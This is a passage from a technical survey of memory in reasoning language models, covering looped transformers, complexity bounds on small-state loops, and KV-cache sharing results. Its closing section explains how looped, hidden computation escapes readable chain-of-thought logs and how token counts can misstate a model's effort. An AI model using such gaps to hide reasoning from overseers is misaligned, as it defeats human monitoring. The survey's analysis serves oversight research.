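To get from *t* to *s*, the cache must grow with the memory the problem needs and keep every entry that a later step will use. Attention scores are a poor guide to which entries those are because they measure past use. In the counter, the 19th cell changes only once every 262,144 additions, and the machine takes about 650,000 steps between changes without reading it. A system that evicts entries every 256 tokens would have to keep that cell's entry through about 2,500 consecutive rounds of eviction, even though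 no recent token had attended to it.

A model can get around this by copying old information into new tokens before it disappears, as the queue constructions and written summaries do. Neural Garbage Collection could in principle learn to do this, since the reward also shapes what the model writes. But its training responses were only about 1,000 tokens long, which allows few eviction rounds and does little to reward preserving a fact for thousands of tokens.

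A convincing test would keep the cache size fixed while using traces hundreds of times longer than those in training. The Sudoku models passed such a test by using written summaries.

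## How much memory a looped transformer has

The Sudoku models kept their memory small by writing summaries. A looped transformer also keeps its memory small, but it writes no text. It stores intermediate results in hidden vectors and overwrites them, so it needs no rule for what to delete. But its designer has to choose how many vectors the loop carries, and that number limits what the model can compute, however long it runs.

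### What an iteration overwrites

A looped transformer applies its block of layers *T* times before it produces an answer. Each iteration replaces the previous iteration's vectors with the same number of new ones, so increasing *T* adds computation time but not memory.

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) measures memory as the number of bits that one step can change and a later step can read. This excludes the weights, the input, and any workspace that the model needs only within a step. Let *d* be the number of entries in a vector and *p* the number of bits per entry.

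A full-sequence loop carries one vector for each of the *n* input positions, for a total of *n* · *d* · *p* bits. A compressed loop carries only *s* vectors, called slots, which take *s* · *d* · *p* bits. The slots attend to the input at every iteration, but nothing on the input side changes. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a similar model that repeatedly refines a fixed-size workspace instead of generating thoughts one by one. In append-only chain-of-thought, the memory is the written text, so the number of bits is proportional to the trace length.

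For example, take an input of 1,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 entries with 16 bits each, and a vocabulary of 128,000, for which a token takes 17 bits:

| | After 1,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed loop, 8 slots | 0.52 million bits | 0.52 million bits |
| Full-sequence loop | 65.5 million bits | 65.5 million bits |
| Append-only chain-of-thought | 0.017 million bits | 17 million bits |

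A step is one iteration of a loop or one token of chain-of-thought. The chain-of-thought has more memory than the compressed loop after about 31,000 tokens, and more than the full-sequence loop after about 3.9 million. Doubling the input doubles the full-sequence loop's memory but doesn't change the compressed loop's.

Zhang leaves out the KV cache because the model can recompute it from the text, but the cache takes up most of the memory on real hardware. In the 8-billion-parameter model from the section on memory costs, the cache for a million tokens would take up 131 GB, compared with 8 MB for the full-sequence loop's 1,000 vectors.

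### Simulating a compressed loop in little memory

Zhang proves that a Turing machine can simulate a compressed loop in memory of order

*s* · *d* · *p* + log *n* + log *T*,

not counting the read-only tape that holds the input.

The machine stores the slots and computes each iteration from them. The hard part is attention, because each slot attends to all *n* input tokens, and *n* scores would take up too much room. Instead of storing them, the machine goes through the input and the old slots three times for each slot it updates:

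1. It computes every score and remembers only the highest, which it needs to keep the softmax numbers in range.
2. It computes the scores again and adds up their exponentials.
3. It computes them a third time, turns each into a weight, and adds the weighted value to a running total.

The key and value for an input token depend only on the token, its position and the weights, so the machine can recompute them when needed. The feed-forward network then works on one slot at a time. Since slots can attend to each other, the machine keeps the old slots until all the new ones are ready, which doubles the storage. It then adds one to a counter and reuses the same workspace for the next iteration.

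In the bound, the log *n* term covers the memory for the address of the current input token, and the log *T* term covers the counter, so going from a thousand iterations to a million adds only ten bits. The simulation is slow, though. With 8 slots and 1,000 tokens, the machine computes about 24,000 keys for each attention head in each layer, while the transformer computes 1,008.

The proof assumes that numbers have order log *n* bits and that a program with order log *n* memory can compute any bit of the weights.

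### Problems that a small state can't solve

A quantity is polylogarithmic in *n* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of log *n*. For an input of a million bits, log *n* is about 20 and its cube is about 8,000. If *s* · *d* · *p* and log *T* are both polylogarithmic, the simulation needs only polylogarithmic memory. The condition on log *T* allows any polynomial number of iterations, and somewhat more.

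Zhang uses this to separate compressed loops from chain-of-thought. The argument relies on P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a program with order log *n* memory can translate every other problem in P into it. One example is the circuit value problem, where the task is to compute the output of a circuit of logic gates, given the circuit and its inputs.

Suppose a small-state loop could solve the circuit value problem. A program could then solve any other problem in P by translating it into a circuit and simulating the loop on that circuit. The circuit might be too large to store, but the program could recompute each bit when the simulated loop reads it, so all of P would lie inside polylogarithmic space.

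Complexity theorists generally assume that polylogarithmic space doesn't contain P, but they have proved only that the two classes are different. If they're right, no small-state loop can solve a P-complete problem. Append-only chain-of-thought with polynomially many tokens can, since it solves every problem in P.

A looped transformer with a small state cannot solve some problems, whether or not the conjecture holds, because a machine with substantially more memory can provably solve more problems. The conjecture is needed only to show that at least one of these problems is in P, where polynomial-length chain-of-thought can solve it.

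The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, so it sets no practical limit on short inputs. For example, the 8 slots in the table hold more bits than an input of 30,000 tokens.

The argument also doesn't apply to full-sequence loops. In these loops, the key at each position depends on a vector that earlier iterations have changed. The machine can't recompute the key from the input without redoing those iterations, so it has to store all *n* vectors. The bound becomes order *n* · *d* · *p* + log *n* + log *T*, which is at least linear in the input length, so there is no longer a contradiction.

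### A loop as a computer

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) shows how a full-sequence loop can use its memory by dividing the sequence into a scratchpad, memory cells and a list of instructions. Every instruction has the same form, called SUBLEQ, which is enough on its own to write any program. It subtracts the number in cell *a* from the number in cell *b*, stores the result in *b*, and jumps to instruction *c* if the result is zero or less.

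To fetch a number, the loop has to attend to the position that stores it. Each position's label is its index in binary, with −1 in place of 0. With 16 positions, a label's dot product with itself is 4, and with any other label at most 2, so a sufficiently steep softmax puts nearly all its weight on the matching position. The loop copies the number into the scratchpad, subtracts, and copies the result back over the old value. A block of nine layers with two attention heads does all this in one iteration.

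The million additions of 7 from the first section take three instructions:

1. Subtract −7 from the total and go to instruction 2.
2. Subtract 1 from the counter, and stop if the result is zero.
3. Subtract 0 from 0 and, since the result is zero, go back to instruction 1.

The loop needs about three million iterations but only five 24-bit memory cells, which hold the total, the counter and the constants −7, 1 and 0.

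*ALTA* (2024) gives a version that takes three layers per instruction instead of nine and lets a program modify its own instructions. But the size of its feed-forward network grows with the cube of the number of values a cell can hold, so 24-bit cells would need more than 10²¹ hidden units.

With idealised attention, a loop like that of Giannou and colleagues can run any polynomial-space computation if it has polynomially many positions and is allowed exponentially many iterations. By Zhang's bound it can't do more, so its limit is PSPACE, the same as for a single context with erasing.

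### Copying a chain of thought into blank positions

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a looped transformer can also reproduce *m* tokens of any transformer's chain-of-thought in *m* iterations if *m* blank positions follow the input. The looped block needs only a constant number of layers more than the original transformer.

Each iteration fills in one blank. The loop converts the output at the last filled position into a token and passes it one place to the right, where it becomes input for the next iteration. The feed-forward network uses a counter stored at each position to determine which positions to leave unchanged.

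This construction saves no memory compared with append-only chain-of-thought, because it reserves a position for every token before it starts. It also wastes computation. With 1,000 input tokens and a 10,000-token chain, the loop updates 11,000 positions 10,000 times, or 110 million updates. An ordinary model with a KV cache processes each of the 11,000 tokens once.

A loop needs far fewer iterations when it can work on many positions at once. In the cup game from the first section, following *n* swaps one by one takes *n* tokens. Saunshi and colleagues show that a looped one-layer transformer can combine the swaps in about log *n* iterations, so 1,000 swaps take about 10 iterations.

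They also trained looped models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. On sums of 32 numbers, a single layer got 0.0% right after one pass and 99.6% after 12 passes. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers scored 100%.

### Parallel problems

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) generalise this advantage. They describe a computation as a graph with a node for each intermediate result and an arrow to each result that depends on it. Chain-of-thought evaluates the graph one node at a time, so its length is proportional to the number of nodes. A looped transformer can evaluate all nodes at the same level together, so the number of iterations is proportional to the graph's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, but the graph has a depth of 10.

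Xu and Sato compare loops with chain of thought using the classes TCᵏ, which are defined like TC⁰ except that the circuit's depth can grow as (log *n*)ᵏ. Loops with order (log *n*)ᵏ iterations solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. The same number of chain-of-thought tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, because a circuit of constant depth can simulate log *n* tokens at a time. If the two classes differ, as theorists expect, loops solve more problems in the same number of steps. For example, order (log *n*)² iterations are enough to solve linear equations, or to check whether two groups can be completely paired off using only permitted pairs.

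The results depend on the looped transformer having enough memory. In an earlier version, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), Xu and Sato assumed that the parallel evaluation never needs to hold more than order *n* intermediate values, because looping doesn't lengthen the sequence. The later version lets the width *d* grow with the size of the graph, so the vectors have room for all the values.

A looped transformer needs enough iterations as well as enough memory. A program can evaluate a circuit of polylogarithmic depth in polylogarithmic memory by recomputing gates when it needs them. So under the conjecture in Zhang's theorem, even a full-sequence loop can't solve P-complete problems in polylogarithmically many iterations, at least if a simple program can generate its weights.

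Xu and Sato also trained small models on four parallel problems. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding whether a path connects two points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
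| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The loops needed fewer steps, but each one updates the whole sequence. Xu and Sato argue that the time per step is still comparable, since a chip generating one token spends most of its time reading the cache.

### Sampling and approximate counting

Chain-of-thought has an advantage on problems where randomness helps. One example is estimating how many settings of the variables satisfy a logical formula made of alternatives, such as "(*x* and *y*) or (not *x* and *z*)". An algorithm that samples settings at random can get within any chosen percentage of the answer, with high probability, in polynomial time. No known deterministic algorithm does as well.

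A model with chain-of-thought can run the randomized algorithm because it samples its tokens. A loop computes deterministically until it produces an output token, so a loop that matched this accuracy in polynomially many iterations would be a deterministic algorithm for the problem. Xu and Sato conclude that chain-of-thought can solve some counting and sampling problems that loops can't, assuming some of these problems require randomness.

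That assumption is shakier than the others in this section. It would be false if deterministic algorithms could replace randomized ones with only a polynomial slowdown, as many complexity theorists expect. The advantage would also disappear if the loop received random bits in some of its blank positions, because it could then run the same algorithm.

The difference still showed up when Xu and Sato trained models to produce random valid colourings of a graph. The chain-of-thought model spread its answers more evenly over the possibilities, while the looped model favoured a small subset of them.

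### A loop and an erasing model on the same formula

A full-sequence loop and a PENCIL model both reuse memory, and the 30-variable, 60-clause formula from the section on PENCIL shows how they differ. In the worst case, PENCIL writes 75 billion tokens for this formula but never has more than 274 in its context.

The formula takes up 90 positions. A looped transformer could store the search path in 184 blank positions after the formula, one symbol in each, as PENCIL does. In principle it could work without the blank positions, because the values tried so far and their results fit in about a hundred bits, and a single vector has tens of thousands of bits.

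A loop that copied PENCIL's search one token per iteration would update 274 positions 75 billion times, or about 21 trillion updates. PENCIL processes about 77 billion tokens, including the answers it has to recompute. But a loop can check all 60 clauses at once. If it tried one complete combination of values per iteration and packed the search path into the existing vectors, it would need about 1.1 billion iterations and 97 billion updates, close to PENCIL's total.

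The input length and the number of blanks determine a looped transformer's memory before the loop starts. PENCIL's context grows as the search goes deeper and shrinks as it returns, so nobody has to estimate the depth beforehand, as long as the context at its longest fits in the window.

Training is also much further along for models that use summaries than for looped transformers. Xu and Sato's loops ran for at most 8 iterations in these tests, and Saunshi and colleagues' ran for 12 on addition, while the Sudoku models with summaries solved puzzles that took millions of tokens.

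### Following pointers with too few slots

Zhang tested the effect of slots on a pointer-chasing task. Each of 16 cells points to a cell, and the model must follow the pointers for four hops from *k* starting cells and report all *k* endpoints. An answer counts as correct only if every endpoint is right. Each compressed loop ran for 16 iterations and had vectors of 64 entries. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten training runs.

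| Starting cells | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Full-sequence loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| 2 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 54 | 100 |

The loop always failed when it had fewer slots than starting cells. Having as many slots as starting cells wasn't always enough, since with 8 of each the loop got only 4% right. With 16 slots and 8 starting cells, accuracy ranged from 11% to 99% between runs. Zhang attributes such differences to whether training finds a workable way to route information between slots.

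The space bound doesn't explain these failures. Identifying one of 16 cells takes four bits, so the endpoints for 8 starting cells take 32 bits, which fit in one slot. The experiment suggests that trained loops tend to use a separate slot for each thing they track instead of packing several into one vector. A loop may therefore run out of usable memory long before it reaches the space bound.

A second experiment used associative recall, in which the model reads *N* pairs of keys and values and must give the value for a key. The model was not a looped transformer but one with gated linear attention, which replaces the growing KV cache with a state of fixed size. Zhang varied the state dimension from 4 to 128 and recorded the smallest that reached 90% accuracy in each of five runs:

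| Pairs to remember | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4–16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16–64 |
| 24 | 64 | 32–128 |

Ordinary attention, which keeps every pair in its cache, was right at least 99.9% of the time. Linear attention without gates reached 98% with 8 pairs but only 11% with 16 and 9% with 24, even at the best state size for each. Accuracy therefore depends on how a model updates its memory as well as how much it has.

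### Memory tokens for Sudoku

In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) varied the memory of a looped transformer that solves hard Sudoku puzzles. The model has one layer, which it applies up to 18 times to the 81 cells and to extra vectors called memory tokens. It learns when to stop.

| Memory tokens | Puzzles solved in three training runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3%, 2.6%, 2.7% |
| 4 | 55.5%, 55.8%, 5.4% |
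| 8 | 56.6%, 57.7%, 57.9% |
| 16 | 57.7%, 56.5%, 56.6% |
| 32 | 57.4%, 57.4%, 54.4% |
| 64 | 56.7%, 54.9%, 4.5% |

The model fails without memory tokens and succeeds with eight, although they increase the loop's state only from 81 vectors to 89. The model without them already carried a vector for every cell, so it can't have failed for lack of bits. Other looped designs solve these puzzles without memory tokens, and Sapunov concludes that the need for them is specific to this minimal architecture. Zhang likewise treats the result as motivation rather than as a test of the theorem.

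Extra memory partly replaced extra iterations. When training penalised long computations, the model stopped after an average of 11.6 iterations with 8 memory tokens, 10.3 with 32 and 8.3 with 64. Accuracy stayed at about 57% up to 32 tokens and was 55% with 64. The total number of position updates rose slightly, so the larger memory saved time but not computation. This comparison is based on one training run per setting.

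More iterations also helped without any extra memory, up to a point. A model trained with at most 18 iterations solved 52% of a set of puzzles after 18 iterations, 66% after 36, and 64% after 64.

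## Combining loops with written tokens

A looped transformer can also apply its block several times, write a token, and start again with that token in its context. It can then carry out each step of a computation as either a token or an iteration. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu apply this to the queue constructions from the section on sliding windows. Looping *L* times per token reduces both the number of tokens and the window length by a factor of about *L*.

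### Three steps per token

In the small counter from that section, for example, the queue holds a three-digit binary number, lowest digit first, followed by #. Each step needs only the oldest symbol in the queue and the carry from the newest symbol.

Suppose the model loops three times per token and each iteration performs one step of the counter. Each iteration has its own KV cache, so the second iteration, for example, can read only what it stored for earlier tokens. The symbol a step needs must therefore already be in the cache of the iteration that performs that step.

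The counter starts at three, written as 1 1 0 #. Before generation begins, the three caches for token 1 hold 1, 1 and 0, and token 2 is # with a carry of 1.

| Token | Iteration | Starts from, and stores | Reads from the previous token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | #, carry 1 | 1 | 0, carry 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, carry 1 | 1 | 0, carry 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0, carry 1 | 0 | 1, carry 0 (written as token 3) |
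| 3 | 1 | 1, carry 0 | # | #, carry 1 |
| 3 | 2 | #, carry 1 | 0 | 1, carry 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, carry 0 | 0 | 0, carry 0 (written as token 4) |

The results are 0 0 1 #, which represents four, followed by the first two digits of five. Only every third result becomes a token. Each iteration reads exactly one token back, so a window of two tokens is enough, whereas the version without loops needed four.

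This works because the queue has four symbols, so the symbol a step needs is three steps old, which is exactly one token. With five symbols, it would be four steps old and stored in another iteration's cache, which the step can't read. Every queue's length must therefore be one more than a multiple of *L*, so Zhou and Lu lengthen the queues slightly where necessary.

### What shrinks and what stays the same

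With queues on *k* levels, the looped model needs a window of order *s*/*L* and writes order *t* · *s*^(1/*k*)/*L* tokens to simulate a Turing machine that takes *t* steps in *s* cells. The symbol a step needs must come from an earlier token, so *L* can be at most of order *s*^(1/*k*), the length of the shortest queues.

The earlier example with 1,000 cells had queues of about 10, 100 and 1,000 cells. These lengths are all one more than a multiple of nine, so the model can loop nine times per token. For a million machine steps, ignoring constant factors as before:

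| | No loops | 9 loops per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | about 30 million | about 3.3 million |
| Window, in tokens | 1,000 | 112 |
| Times the model runs its block | about 30 million | about 30 million |
| Positions in the caches, over all iterations | 1,000 | 1,008 |

The model does as much work and stores as much as before, but it now does both outside the text. The number of learned parameters does not depend on *L* because every iteration uses the same block.

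The 20-cell counter is a more extreme case. Its queue has 21 symbols, so the model can loop 20 times per token. It then writes 1.1 million tokens instead of 22 million, in a window of two tokens. Those two tokens have 40 cache positions in total, which hold the counter's 20 digits. Peak context length in tokens therefore doesn't measure a looped model's memory.

### What the construction assumes

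Before generation starts, the caches must hold the input spread over the iterations. In the small counter, the digits 1, 1 and 0 all belong to token 1, but a model that read them as an ordinary prompt would give each digit its own position. Zhou and Lu do not prove that reading a prompt can produce the arrangement they need, and their bounds exclude the resources needed to produce it.

The construction works with softmax attention under specified rounding rules. The correct position scores at least 256 points higher than any other, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds *e*⁻²⁵⁶ to zero. That position therefore gets all the attention weight, however long the window is.

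Zhou and Lu ran no experiments, but they suspect such a computation would be hard for a model to learn. Ordinary training compares the model's tokens with the correct ones, but when a model runs nine loops per token, eight of them produce no token to compare.

### Loops multiply the cache

Existing looped language models keep a cache for each iteration. The fixed memory described in the previous section applies to one pass over a fixed input. When a model generates text, each new token goes through every iteration, and each iteration attends to the keys and values that earlier tokens had at the same iteration. The software has to keep them all, so the cache grows with the number of tokens times the number of loops.

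Ouro-1.4B, a 2025 model with 1.4 billion parameters, runs its 24 layers four times per token. It stores 768 KiB for each token, according to *LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That is six times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model from the section on memory costs. The four loops account for most of the difference, and Ouro's larger number of key-value heads accounts for the rest. A trace of 32,768 tokens would take 26 GB, about ten times the size of the model's weights.

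Each token that stays in the context therefore takes up more memory in a looped model, so erasing it frees more. Removing 1,000 tokens of finished work would free 786 MB in Ouro-1.4B, compared with 131 MB in the larger model.

### Sharing one cache between iterations

Every iteration computes its keys and values with the same matrices, so one iteration can read entries that another wrote. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used this to save memory in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run a block of four layers 32 times or more. They gave each token a fixed number of cache slots and let later iterations overwrite the entries of earlier ones.

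With 32 iterations, each with its own cache, Huginn scored 5.66 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten. When the iterations shared four cache slots, which cut the looped layers' cache to an eighth, it scored 5.86. Each score has a standard error of about 0.39, so this test could not have detected a moderate loss.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tried keeping only one of Ouro's four caches, which each store one iteration. The model needed all four while reading the prompt, and sharing one cache at that stage lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by more than 10 points. During generation, keeping only the last iteration's cache lowered the score from 78.92% to 78.85%, while keeping only the first iteration's lowered it to 18.73%.

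In later tests, results varied widely between models. In this table, the shared cache always comes from the last iteration. Core is a combined score over many standard tests.

| Model and test | Separate caches | One shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, Core | 40.97 | 40.53 |
| Ouro-1.4B, Core | 54.57 | 25.17 |
| Ouro, MATH-500, shared during generation | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, MATH-500, up to 8,000 tokens | 84.5 | 47.0 |
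| Koi-4B, MATH-500 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Koi-4B, questions on long documents | 68.3 | 65.3 |

The Core scores come from Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*. The score of 47.0, from the main results table in *LoopKV*, implies a loss of 37.5 points, though a footnote there gives 44.4. Both losses are far larger than the two points Zhu and colleagues measured. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of Ouro trained to reason at length, and small errors probably build up over thousands of tokens. The two teams also used different software, so length may not be the only cause.

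*One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes Koi-4B, an NVIDIA model from the same year. Only three of its six attention layers are inside the loop, so running the loop four times multiplies the cache by 2.5 instead of 4. For a request of 128,000 tokens, sharing one cache across the loops reduces its size from 7.5 to 3.0 GiB, the same as with one loop. Across 11 tests, the effect of sharing on scores ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 2.3.

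For models that can't share everything, *LoopKV* handles each layer in each loop separately, storing its entries with four bits per number, storing them with two, or reusing the last loop's. This cut Ouro-1.4B's cache from 768 to 155 KiB per token with no significant loss on six sets of tests. The compressed cache is still larger than the 8-billion-parameter model's uncompressed one.

### Why some models can share and others can't

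Prairie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were trained. Huginn was trained with a random number of iterations, so it had to predict well wherever it stopped. This pushes the hidden vectors towards a fixed point, a state that further iterations hardly change. The keys and values then hardly change either, so the last iteration's entries can replace those from earlier iterations.

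To test this, Prairie and colleagues trained models of four sizes, using a random number of iterations in one version of each and a constant number in the other. Sharing raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 0.02 in the models trained with a random number of iterations and by 1.3 to 3.1 in those trained with a constant number.

Training with random depth isn't always enough. Parcae, a released 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained this way, yet sharing the cache raised its perplexity from 10.8 to about 17,000. Nearly all the increase came from the first layer in the first iteration, where sharing shifted every token's vector in about the same way. Keeping separate cache entries for that layer in that iteration brought perplexity back to 10.8. Prairie and colleagues also developed a short extra training stage that teaches the first iteration to work with the last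 iteration's cache.

Training with a shared cache from the start is difficult because training processes all the tokens in parallel, so the last iteration's keys and values don't exist yet when the tokens go through the first iteration. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) takes the missing entries from a separate pass with ordinary attention, then trains the model to make the two kinds of entry agree. This recovered 81–89% of the prediction quality lost by sharing the cache.

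Other designs change which iterations write to the cache:

- Licakova, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, let only selected iterations write entries, which later iterations reuse. Performance stayed close to that of separate caches.
- *LoopFold* (2026) reuses the first entries written at each loop depth. This cut storage from seven full caches to five and raised perplexity from 7.62 to 7.68.
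- *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) keeps one full cache and gives each other iteration a short buffer of recent tokens. With four loops, 32,768 tokens and buffers of 100, each layer would store 33,068 entries instead of 131,072.

Cache sharing would break Zhou and Lu's construction, which uses the caches as separate memory. In the small counter, token 2 stores #, 0 and 0 in its three caches, and the next token needs all three values. If each iteration overwrote the previous one's cache, the # would be lost. The iterations also never converge, because each one performs a new step.

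A model that performs just as well when its iterations share a cache is therefore probably not using its loops this way. The training that lets iterations share a cache without hurting performance also seems to discourage this use, because it rewards iterations that refine one answer over iterations that each do something different. Nobody has tested this directly.

### What a reader can still see

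A model that erases its steps has to write them first, so the server can save every token before deleting it. For the 30-variable formula from the section on PENCIL, the log would have 75 billion tokens, which is too many for a person to read, but a program could search it for a particular branch. Looped steps never become text, so a log of the 20-cell counter with 20 loops per token would contain only one of every 20 results.

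Based on their construction, Zhou and Lu conjecture that a real looped model could move a substantial part of its chain-of-thought into its hidden vectors, and that the number of tokens a model writes is not necessarily a measure of how much step-by-step computation it performs. They also suggest using the loop count as an explicit budget for hidden computation, and training the model on selected intermediate states so that it doesn't have to write out every step.

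Koi-4B offers some evidence on how loops affect the token count. Ladhak and colleagues ran the same model with one to four loops. With four, its responses were 32.7% shorter than with one, while its estimated score on a broad index of tests rose from 18 to 29. Each token took about twice as long to generate, so a full response took about 1.4 times as long. Judging the model's effort by the length of its text would therefore have been misleading.

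Ladhak and colleagues see this as consistent with hidden computation replacing written reasoning. But a more accurate model may also write less because it has fewer mistakes to correct, and the token counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

If the number of loops per token is constant and public, an outsider can multiply it by the number of tokens to calculate the amount of hidden computation. This doesn't work when the model decides for each token when to stop. Geiping and colleagues tried such a rule on Huginn, which stopped once another iteration hardly changed its prediction. It took on average 3.5 more iterations per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The provider would have to log the iterations for each token, and even then the log would record only the amount of hidden computation.

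The content of the hidden reasoning is harder to recover. Geiping and colleagues found some structure in Huginn's hidden vectors, such as a circular path for the number three in a word problem that depended on it. They also acknowledge the concern that hidden reasoning is harder to oversee than a readable chain-of-thought.
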